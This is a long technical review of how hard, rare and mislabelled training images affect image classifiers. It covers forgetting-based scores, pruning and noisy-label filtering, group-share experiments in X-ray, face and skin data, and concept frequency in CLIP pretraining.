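| Time to learn the image | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Average accuracy during training | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average confidence during training | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
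| Number of forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time is clearly better than learning time, but average confidence beats it on CIFAR-10 and average accuracy beats it on CIFAR-100. These figures contradict Maini and colleagues' claim that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The combined score is best in all three columns. Forgetting events do worse than chance on CIFAR-100, probably because networks learn many mislabelled images so late that they have little time left to forget them.

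Maini and colleagues also tested complex and rare images. When they mixed MNIST digits with the more complex CIFAR-10 photographs, networks learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones, but forgot the mislabelled ones much faster. To test rarity, they gave the five subclasses of each CIFAR-100 superclass between 32 and 500 images, choosing the rare subclasses at random 20 times so that the rare images would not be inherently stranger. Networks learned the smaller subclasses later, but subclass size had almost no relation to forgetting time. A researcher needs both measurements, because late learning suggests that an image is hard and quick forgetting suggests that its label is wrong.

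This distinction can fail for images that break a spurious correlation. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds. These images were correctly labeled, but they had the short forgetting times typical of mislabeled ones.

The theory allows for this, because it assumes that a rare image shares almost nothing with the rest of the data, whereas a waterbird on land shares its background with most of the landbirds. Half of the Waterbirds training set would contain about 1,750 landbirds on land and 28 waterbirds on land, so continued training on that half would push the network to label a waterbird on land as a landbird, much as it would correct a wrong label.

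### Separate scores for the bird and the background

Fazla and Hashemi calculated EL2N scores for Waterbirds images with two networks, one trained on the full images and the other on the birds alone. In the two examples they show, removing the background changed the score considerably. They conclude that an ordinary bird can get a higher score than an unusual one purely because of its background. A single score can't show whether the difficulty comes from the bird, the background or a mismatch between them.

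They therefore propose a score with two parts, calculated from two networks:

1. The first network learns the spurious feature. After each pass through the data, an image gets a new weight of exp(−loss / median loss). An image with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median has a weight of 0.05. The network therefore concentrates on images it already finds easy, most of which have a matching background.
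2. The second network learns the core features. During training, its outputs are added to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities, which no longer change. Suppose the second network is still undecided about an image. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the image pulls on the second network with a strength of only 0.01. If the first network gives it 0.01, the pull is 0.99. The second network therefore learns mostly from images whose background is misleading.

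Each part of the score is an image's average loss over the training of one network. A clear picture of a duck on land should have a high spurious score and a low core score.

To check the core score, Fazla and Hashemi compared it with the average loss of a network trained only on cut-out birds. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the scores and losses had a cosine similarity of 0.918. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when they rank the images differently.

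The stronger evidence comes from using the score to choose training data. The algorithm first selects images with high spurious scores, which should be mostly minority images. It fills the rest of the subset with majority images, drawing them from every level of core difficulty when the subset is small. A subset with ten per cent of Waterbirds has about 480 images, enough for all 240 minority images and as many majority images.

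A standard network reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% when trained on this subset, and 81.2% when trained on the full dataset with the classes weighted equally. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In Coloured MNIST, a digit's colour usually matches its label, and in this version of UrbanCars, a car's background usually matches its label.

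| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| 10% with the lowest EL2N | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| 10% with the highest EL2N | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| 10% chosen by the two-part score | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |
| Random 10% with balanced groups | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |

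The method in the last row requires group labels, which the two-part score does not. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing at random from balanced groups works about as well as the two-part score, so most of the benefit there probably comes from finding the minority images rather than from measuring core difficulty. The two-part score has a clearer advantage on MetaShift. It also does better on Coloured MNIST, but the result for balanced groups varied by almost 14 points between runs.

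### Discarding hard images as label noise

One way to clean a dataset is to keep the images with low loss and treat the rest as mislabelled. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes this rule as widely adopted because networks learn simple patterns before they memorize wrong labels. But minority images also have high losses early in training.

With two classes, the images a network misclassifies are those with the highest losses, so a rule that discards high-loss images as noise would discard these first. Based on Liu and colleagues' error counts for Waterbirds, discarding their early-stopped network's errors would remove 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but only about four of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Landbirds would then outnumber waterbirds on land by about 500 to 1, up from 62 to 1.

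*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) observed a similar failure with rare classes when it tested Co-teaching, a small-loss method, on skin images with 20% label noise. In two minority classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled ones. Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled images in these classes early in training, and accuracy on both classes fell to zero. In the largest class, correctly labelled images tended to have much lower losses than mislabelled ones, so the method worked as intended. The benchmark examined small classes rather than small attribute groups, but a filter based only on loss treats both the same way.

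*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) also found that early losses do not separate wrong labels from correctly labelled images that are hard to learn. Its method tracks how the network's predictions change over time and recovers many correctly labelled images that a loss threshold would reject. The method could also help minority images if it tracks them for long enough, because their margins may fall at first, which would make them look mislabelled.

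### Keeping or removing the hardest images

Dataset pruning selects a subset of the training images to save computation. Researchers who keep the hardest images usually assume that the easy ones are redundant. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested how pruning affects minority groups by training networks on 40% of each dataset, with the classes balanced as far as the data allowed. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

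| Dataset | Random | Highest EL2N | Lowest EL2N | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% | 83.3% |
| Coloured MNIST | 62.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% | 64.0% |
| CelebA | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% | 71.1% |

Keeping the hardest images was better than random selection on six of the eight image datasets and equal to it on one. On the eighth, CelebA, keeping the easiest images gave the best result.

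A shortage of blond men probably doesn't explain this. A 40% subset of CelebA split equally between blond and non-blond people would need about 32,600 blond images, but the training set contains only 24,267. If the subsets were balanced this way, each would include every blond image, and the selection rule would affect only the non-blond ones. Perhaps the hardest non-blond images show light brown hair or have wrong labels, and a network trained on them predicts "blond" less often. Training on the easiest non-blond images, which show clearly dark hair, would make it predict "blond" more often.

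Keeping the hardest images also stops working when the subset is too small. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that it improved worst-group accuracy only when the subset contained more than about 10% of the data for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and more than 40% for MetaShift. This fits Fazla and Hashemi's result on MetaShift, where keeping the hardest 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.2%.

To separate the effect of difficulty from that of group balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of images from each group in small subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Choosing the hardest images within each group gave the same worst-group accuracy as choosing at random, or lower. The very hardest images may be mislabeled or too odd to be useful. In line with this, leaving out the 3% of images with the highest EL2N scores improved results on subsets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds, even though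 it slightly strengthened the spurious correlation. Such images seem to do less harm when there is more data. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* found that dropping the highest-scoring images stopped helping once the subset grew from 40% to 50% of the data.

*Diversity without Labels* (Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that variety matters more than hardness when choosing training images. Fazla and Hashemi's comparison partly supports this. Combining EL2N with a CLIP-based measure of image similarity raised worst-group accuracy for 10% subsets from 35.2% to 78.0% on MetaShift and from 28.5% to 58.4% on UrbanCars, but lowered it from 52.7% to 28.2% on Coloured MNIST.

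Mulchandani and Kim recommend removing the hardest images instead, because they found that a network can learn a shortcut from a few hard images. They added a line to 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class, 2% of that class, and tested the network on images of another class with the same line. The network misclassified almost all of these test images as the first class when the 100 images were the hardest in their class, and almost none when they were the easiest. This result fits Nagarajan and colleagues' work, which suggested that networks use a shortcut to fit difficult images.

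In the experiment with glasses, removing the hardest 10% of the images of men with glasses, about 1% of the training set, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the images of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, did not improve it. Removing a small share of the hardest images from each class also worked, so in this case the researchers did not need to know who wore glasses.

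The same rule would be harmful on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is strong and the hardest images are mostly minority images. There, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to remove hard images from the majority groups only, and they also equalised the two classes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. The pruning also made the groups more equal in size, so the gain may not depend on removing the hardest images in particular.

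*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) gives each class a quota proportional to its error rate on held-out images, then fills the quota at random instead of ranking individual images. On CIFAR-100, halving the training set this way raised a VGG-19's accuracy on its worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered its average accuracy by less than six points. Pruning with a score based on how much an image's predictions fluctuate gave some of the best average accuracies, but removed entire classes when only 10% of the data was kept. On Waterbirds, the quotas produced training sets that favoured the minority groups, and worst-group accuracy improved substantially whether the quotas were filled at random or with the images that had the highest EL2N.

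## Rarity or inherent difficulty: experiments that change a group's share

A high difficulty score doesn't show whether a group's images would still be hard if the training set contained more of them. Researchers can test this by training the same network several times and changing only the group's share of the training images. Most of these experiments use pictures of people, partly because audits had found large differences in accuracy between groups.

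### What audits can show

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested object-recognition programs on photographs of household items from many countries. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. Some items look different from place to place, such as soap, which may be a bar in one home and a pump bottle in another.

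In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested commercial programs that identify people from their faces. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of them, though not all, performed unequally by sex or race. The evaluators suspected that the training data was the cause but couldn't check, because the programs were proprietary. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) points out that NIST's report lists "analyze cause and effect" among the things the evaluators did not do.

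Recent audits still find gaps between skin types. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical models, tested on photographs of ten common skin conditions, both did worst on the darkest of six skin types. On that type, MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1% and LLaVA-Med scored 9.8%.

An audit measures a program's accuracy for each group, but the groups usually differ in several ways at once. Photographs from poorer homes may be scarce in the training data and also darker or more cluttered. The makeup of the test set can mislead too. Face identification compares a photograph with a gallery of known people, and Cherepanova and colleagues warn that an audit can underestimate bias if the gallery is skewed in the same way as the training set. A gallery of mostly men presumably contains more men who could be mistaken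 for any given man, which would offset the benefit of training on more men.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of a shop theft. They held him for about 30 hours, and the city later paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. We can't conclude from this case alone that a shortage of Black faces in the training data caused the false match.

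The studies below of skin and X-ray classifiers measure test errors and did not follow patients, but such errors could have serious consequences. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) cites ten-year melanoma survival of 73% for Black patients and 88% for white patients, though those figures reflect medical care as a whole, not the effect of software.

### Four explanations and their predictions

A group's high error rate could have at least four causes. The training set may contain too few images of the group. A misleading correlation may link the group to the wrong label. The group's images may carry less information because of poor exposure, something covering the subject, or subtler signs of disease. The group's labels may also be wrong more often.

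| Cause | Effect of raising the group's share | Gap at equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Too few images | Accuracy rises, most steeply at first | Closes |
| Misleading correlation | Small if the group's mix of labels stays the same | Remains unless the label mix also changes |
| Less informative images | Accuracy may rise but levels off below the other group's | Remains |
| Worse labels | Accuracy may rise but levels off below the other group's | Remains, but shrinks if someone corrects the test labels |

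The prediction for correlations follows from the Bayes formula. Doubling the number of men in CelebA without changing the proportion who are blond would give the network twice as many blond men to learn from. But the starting odds for a man would stay at 48 to 1 against "blond", so being male would count against that label as much as before.

*Representation Matters* (2021) models the expected loss on a group g as

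loss ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training images from the group, n is the total number of training images, and the other symbols are constants specific to each group. The first term shrinks as the group gets more images, and the second shrinks with more images of any kind. The last term, δ, is a floor that no amount of data removes. Scarcity raises the first term, while unclear images and wrong test labels raise the floor.

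For example, suppose the training set has a fixed size and a group with a share s of it has a loss of 0.05/√s. The loss is 0.158 at a share of 10%, 0.071 at 50% and 0.050 at 100%, so most of the improvement comes before the group reaches half the data. Now suppose a second group has the same loss curve plus a constant 0.05 that more images don't remove. At equal shares its loss is 0.121, against 0.071 for the first group. The losses are equal, at 0.107, only when the second group supplies 78% of the images. Compared with equal shares, this split lowers the second group's loss by 0.014 and raises the first group's by 0.036.

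Most of these experiments keep the total number of images fixed, so adding an image to one group means removing one from another. A gap can therefore narrow because the classifier gets worse on the group it handled better, without improving on the other.

### Chest X-rays of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases. They used 48,568 X-rays each time and varied women's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. The male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease, so sex by itself could not predict the diagnosis. They repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

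Networks trained on only one sex consistently did worse on the other. Average performance on a sex was significantly lower even when it made up 25% of the training images than when it made up half. Raising its share from half to all of the images brought no significant improvement. This matches the curve in the example, and the same decline appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other types of network. These results are good evidence that scarcity can lower accuracy.

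Scarcity may not explain the whole gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, note that for some diseases in that study, accuracy on one sex stayed poor even when the network trained only on that sex. They repeated the experiment on the same two collections, NIH and CheXpert, with 0%, 50% and 100% women. They used only one X-ray per patient because some patients had more than a hundred and could dominate the results.

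For most combinations of disease and dataset, classifiers did not always do better on whichever sex was in the majority during training, as they would have if scarcity were the only cause. In NIH, they detected collapsed lungs better in men whatever the training mix, even when trained only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women.

One proposed reason for worse results on women is that breast tissue obscures part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues tested this by cutting off the lower two fifths of every X-ray. Performance fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. The reversal between collections also counts against an anatomical cause, because anatomy doesn't change between hospitals.

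They then trained a network on each collection and tested it on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test X-rays came from NIH, whichever collection the network had trained on. This places the cause mainly in the test images or their labels.

Chest drains are one possible explanation for the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that networks detect a collapsed lung far more easily when the X-ray shows a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that in NIH, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which would make the men's cases easier. In CheXpert, the rates among patients with the condition are almost equal (50.5% and 50.2%), but among those without it, 23.0% of men have a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. A classifier that used only the presence of a drain would therefore have an AUC of 0.64 for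 men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert. These differences match the direction of the reversal, but nobody has shown that drains account for its full size.

Label errors are another possible explanation. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it can label "no change from previous" as "no finding". When Weng and colleagues chose a diseased X-ray for each patient who had one, performance was considerably better than when they chose each patient's X-ray at random. They take this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. The selection may also have made the task easier, because it leaves only patients with no recorded disease in the healthy group, excluding recovered patients whose X-rays might still look abnormal.

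A different approach is to combine datasets. According to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues halved the gaps in detection rates between groups by training on three datasets together. The paper credits demographic diversity, but combining datasets also varies the hospitals, equipment and labelling, so the result can't isolate the effect of any group's share.

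### Face recognition at different ratios

Face recognition adds a step to ordinary classification. After a network learns to tell thousands of people apart, a program uses its features to judge whether two new photographs show the same person. Researchers can still easily study the effect of a group's share, because they can choose whose faces go into the training set.

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks using two collections of faces, three loss functions and seven mixtures of men and women. The table shows one series, in which all the training sets have the same number of people and images. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs the network accepts when its threshold is set to accept one in 100,000 pairs of different people.

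| Women's share of training set | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.1% | 81.5% | 98.4% | 84.6% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| 75% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 76.9% | 90.5% | 79.2% | 88.7% |

Increasing a group's share of the training set helps. Among Caucasians, raising women's share from 25% to 50% narrows the gap between men and women from 8.9 points to 5.8. But women remain behind even when they make up 75% of the training set, and a network trained only on women does worse on Caucasian women (90.5%) than one trained only on men does on Caucasian men (96.1%). Scarcity can't explain this remaining 5.6-point difference. For African American women, the best training set included some men.

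With larger balanced training sets, accuracy was higher for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie in which the network failed for both sexes, accepting only 0.01% of same-person pairs. With the most accurate combination of loss and training data, the gap between the sexes was smallest when women made up 75% of the training set, close to the 78% in the example.

Cherepanova and colleagues found something similar with CelebA. They trained networks on 3,967 people at a time, changing the mix from all women to all men in steps of 10 percentage points. Accuracy on either sex dropped most sharply at the extremes, and adding more people of one sex helped less once that sex made up 10% of the training set. The accuracy gap between the sexes closed when about 90% of the people were women. For most of their networks, accuracy on women dipped slightly once women's share passed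 80%.

Women's photographs may therefore be harder for these networks. Bhatta and colleagues investigated hair as a possible reason. In one collection of police photographs, an automatic count found facial hair in 70% of the images of Caucasian men and 90% of those of African American men. Beards make different men look less alike, which helps a network tell them apart, and longer hair covers more of women's faces.

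To test this, they removed bald and bearded men and paired each woman's photograph with a man's in which the hair covered nearly the same area. Without retraining anything, they then measured how far apart, in standard deviations, men's and women's similarity scores were for pairs of different people.

| Network | Test photographs | Before matching hair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ordinary training set | Caucasian | 0.25 | 0.19 |
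| ArcFace, ordinary training set | African American | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Training set balanced by sex | Caucasian | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Training set balanced by sex | African American | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Matching the test photographs removed between 24% and 79% of the difference in these four comparisons, while balancing the training set had no consistent effect. Random subsets of the same size mostly kept the original gap. The matched sets were small, with 684 photographs of each sex for Caucasians. The facial-hair detector recognised only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American men as clean-shaven, so the men who remained in the matched sets may not be typical. This is still the clearest case of inherently difficult images, and the difficulty comes from hairstyle rather than from women's faces themselves.

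### Face recognition by race

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, varied the racial mix of a training set in 89 ways. Every version had 18 photographs each of 5,000 people from four categories in the source data. They tested each network on 6,000 pairs of photographs per category. The table compares equal shares with mixes in which one category has 40% of the people and the others have 20% each.

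| Training mix | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 40% African | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% |
| 40% Asian | 71.2% | 71.6% | 78.8% | 73.6% |
| 40% Caucasian | 71.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% | 74.8% |
| 40% Indian | 71.1% | 71.8% | 79.7% | 74.3% |

Raising a group's share of the training set from 25% to 40% improved accuracy by 2.9 points for African faces and 0.7 points for Caucasian faces, but did not improve it for Asian or Indian faces. Even when the training set had twice as many African as Caucasian people, accuracy was 5.8 points lower on African faces than on Caucasian faces.

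Stranger still, a network trained only on 7,000 Asian people was less accurate on Asian faces (71.8%) than networks trained only on African people (75.0%) or only on Caucasian people (76.4%). The same happened with Indian faces.

Face size may explain this. Asian and Indian faces fill more of the frame in the training data than in the test data, whereas African and Caucasian faces are similar in size in both. An additional Asian photograph may therefore have helped the network less on the test than an additional African or Caucasian one. If so, the problem comes from how the training images were collected, and counting the images in each group would not reveal it.

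Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise that equal shares did not give the most even results. They measure unevenness by the variance of the four accuracies, which was 13.5 with equal shares and 8.2 with 30% African people. But a very similar mix with 28% had a variance of 12.2, so much of that improvement could be chance. In every row of the table, accuracy was at least 4.7 points higher for Caucasian faces than for any other category. This lead is more reliable than the ranking of individual mixes.

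Balancing sometimes works. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared networks trained on three collections to classify faces by sex. With a collection balanced across combinations of demographic groups, the largest racial gap in detection rates fell by more than half, and overall accuracy dropped slightly. The collections could also differ in picture quality and labelling, so the improvement may not be due to balance alone.

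### Skin tone

Public collections of skin images consist mostly of light skin, so scarcity is an obvious possible explanation when classifiers fail on dark skin. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* cites earlier experiments by Groh and colleagues in which networks did best on skin tones similar to those they had trained on.

In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) ran a small controlled test. They merged the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to sunlight, into three groups. They trained every network on 165 photographs, about half benign and half malignant, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table gives the AUC for each group.

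| Training photographs | Light skin (types 1–2) | Medium (3–4) | Dark (5–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Light only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Medium only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Dark only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Scarcity had some effect. Replacing training photos of dark skin with photos of light skin raised the AUC on light skin from 0.79 to 0.87 and lowered it on dark skin from 0.93 to 0.88. But when the groups had equal shares of the training set, results were worst on light skin by a clear margin. A network trained on no dark skin did about as well on dark skin as on light.

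The source of the photographs may explain this. Shah and colleagues combined two collections, DDI and Fitzpatrick17k. After filtering, Fitzpatrick17k supplied 88% of the light-skin images, 80% of the medium ones and 63% of the dark ones. DDI's diagnoses come from biopsies, while Fitzpatrick17k's images and labels come from two online atlases. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that two dermatologists checked 504 Fitzpatrick17k images and judged only 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the stated disease and 3.4% mislabelled. The light-skin group, which had the largest share of images from this weaker source, had the lowest AUC, as the label explanation predicts, although the two collections could differ in other ways.

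Differences in accuracy between skin tones can also reflect differences in disease. Clinics with more dark-skinned patients may see more eczema and infections, while most training images show possible cancers. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. A network trained on skin cancer had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection dominated by unfamiliar ones. On DDI, where diagnoses are broadly similar across skin tones, the gaps between tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across four networks. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, and another network did worst on the darkest.

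These comparisons involve different tasks, so the sizes of the differences are not directly comparable. Each skin-tone gap is the difference between the best and worst of three groups, each with only 55 to 77 test images. If the groups had equal true accuracy, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1. The study is therefore stronger evidence that unfamiliar diseases affect accuracy than that skin tone has no effect.

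Contrast could matter more than skin tone itself. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that trace the outline of a lesion. Overall skin tone correlated only weakly with their performance, below 0.2 for most measures. In one of the two image collections, performance on every measure correlated with the colour difference between the lesion and the surrounding skin. A pale lesion on pale skin and a dark lesion on dark skin can both be hard to see, and more training images would not make their edges clearer.

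Correlations between accuracy and rarity are difficult to interpret for the same reason. In *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025), accuracy fell where few training images had a similar skin colour, even within the lightest category. The study measured colour as an angle calculated from the pixels. The rare images in that category had angles above 90°, which require a bluish tint that probably comes from the lighting or the camera rather than the skin. Poor image quality, as well as rarity, may therefore explain the lower accuracy.

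### Which groups benefit from a larger share

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied many groups' shares of a fixed-size training set from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. Their data included chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Share made no difference for some groups, such as older patients in the X-ray collection, but mattered a good deal for others. For example, accuracy on skin images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set contained none of them.

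They then checked three common predictors of which groups would benefit: a group's scarcity in the original data, its initial accuracy, and its class imbalance. None predicted the effect consistently. For example, patients with support devices appeared in less than 20% of the original X-rays, yet the network's loss on them did not fall as their share grew.

A better predictor was how differently the network represented the two groups. Alloula and colleagues measured this by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Suppose the network's features for images with the same label differ between groups by a distance of at most ε. Changing the groups' shares and retraining the last layer can then change accuracy on a group by at most

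2ε + (change in overall accuracy)

With ε = 0.05 and a change of 0.01 in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can change by at most 0.11. This is intuitive, because a network that represents sick men and sick women in the same way learns how to classify X-rays of women from X-rays of men.

One experiment trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Accuracy on red and green digits barely depended on how many of each were in the training data, but accuracy on digits above or below 5 fell sharply when their share was small. At the start, the two pairs of groups had equal shares, equal accuracy and the same mix of labels, so none of these three usual predictors could have distinguished the pairs.

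The main experiments probably understate the effect of scarcity. The networks had already trained on a random sample that included both groups, and in most tests only the last layer changed afterwards. Even when a group's share in the second stage was 0%, the network had already trained on examples of it. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks, including some from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large, and the distance between groups still predicted which ones would benefit. In the X-ray and skin data, groups defined by attributes of the image, such as the camera view, were further apart than groups defined by sex or ethnicity.

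### Adding images to the majority

In a simulation with tissue slides from Camelyon17, Hackstein and Bender lowered the minority class's share by keeping it at 100 images and adding images to the majority class. A slide's colour depends partly on the hospital that supplied it. They arranged the data so that one hospital's colour appeared in 90% of the minority images and only 10% of the majority images, which made colour a misleading cue.

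Average accuracy over the four groups was lowest when the classes were equal, and the network partly relied on the hospital's colour. Adding a moderate number of majority images raised accuracy, even though it shrank the minority's share. Accuracy fell again at 30 majority images per minority image.

The rise coincided with an increase in the number of counterexamples. When the classes were equal in size, only 10 majority images had the misleading colour, and at 30 to 1, 300 did. The additional images gave the network more evidence that colour did not determine the class, and more variety from which to learn what the tissue looked like. The correlation between colour and class can't explain the rise, because the cue was nine times as common in the minority class at every ratio and the training batches always contained the two classes in equal numbers.

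Hackstein and Bender attribute the later fall to how severe imbalance affects training. Memorization may also have contributed. When the classes are imbalanced 30 to 1 and batches are balanced, the network sees each minority image 30 times as often as each majority image, so it has many chances to memorize the individual details of the 100 minority images. Only 10 of those images lacked the misleading colour, and that number never increased.

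## Rare attributes in models pretrained on web-scale data

Most developers now start from a network pretrained on millions or billions of images, far more than in Hackstein and Bender's simulation.

The usual example is CLIP, which converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar for an image and other captions. A program can then classify a photograph without any further training by comparing it with a sentence for each class:

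prediction = the class y with the highest cosine similarity between f(image) and g("a photo of a y")

Here f is CLIP's image network and g is its text network. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification. A developer can instead keep the image network and train either a new last layer or the whole network on a small labelled set.

A larger dataset contains more examples of every rare case. If one in a million of the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP showed a waterbird on land, the dataset would contain 400 such pictures, seven times as many as Waterbirds. But if the web has sixty ducks on water for every duck on land, a larger dataset will have about the same ratio, so the starting odds in the Bayes formula will barely change.

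### Accuracy and concept frequency

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how zero-shot accuracy depends on the number of pretraining examples. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly class names and nouns, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the pretraining image-caption pairs in which the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model found it in the image. They then tested CLIP models trained on collections of 3 million to 400 million pairs.

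Average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the test. If b were 10 points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 10 points. The next 10 points would take another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that another 90,000. The line describes averages over concepts of similar frequency, so a single concept can lie far from it.

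Over two thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections. The collections also tended to lack the same concepts. The correlation between concept frequencies in any two collections was between 0.63 and 0.97, so merging several web collections would probably not fill the gaps.

Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the least frequent concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap seemed to narrow for larger models. This comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from that of inherent difficulty, because the concepts include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which have close look-alikes and might be hard to identify at any frequency.

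Two further experiments give limited evidence that rarity itself lowers accuracy. The first removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. This lowered accuracy, but accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's count, so near-copies of the test images don't explain the trend. The second used models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, and their accuracy followed the concept frequencies in the synthetic data. If rare concepts did badly only because they were hard to recognise, changing the mix should have weakened the trend. A cleaner test would vary the count for one concept and keep everything else the same, which neither experiment did.

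Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, found the same relation by counting captions alone. They used one language model to list synonyms of each class name and another to discard captions that used the word in a different sense, such as "tiger shark" when counting tigers. CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet was 60–80%, but it scored below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including the night snake.

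Part of this penalty comes from the class name rather than the image. "ATM" is ten times as frequent as "cash machine" in the pretraining captions. When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, zero-shot accuracy improved, even though the images and the network were unchanged. A network may recognise a cash machine well but link it only weakly to that phrase. Low zero-shot accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network has failed to learn what a rare thing looks like.

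Deliberately balancing the data has only partly worked. MetaCLIP, a later model of the same type, was trained on the results of searching the web for 500,000 phrases, with at most 20,000 image-text pairs kept for each. The average was about 1,200 pairs per phrase, and more than half of the phrases had fewer than 50. Parashar and colleagues also point out that pictures collected for "keyboard" often contain a mouse and a computer, so equal counts for each phrase would not remove the associations between objects.

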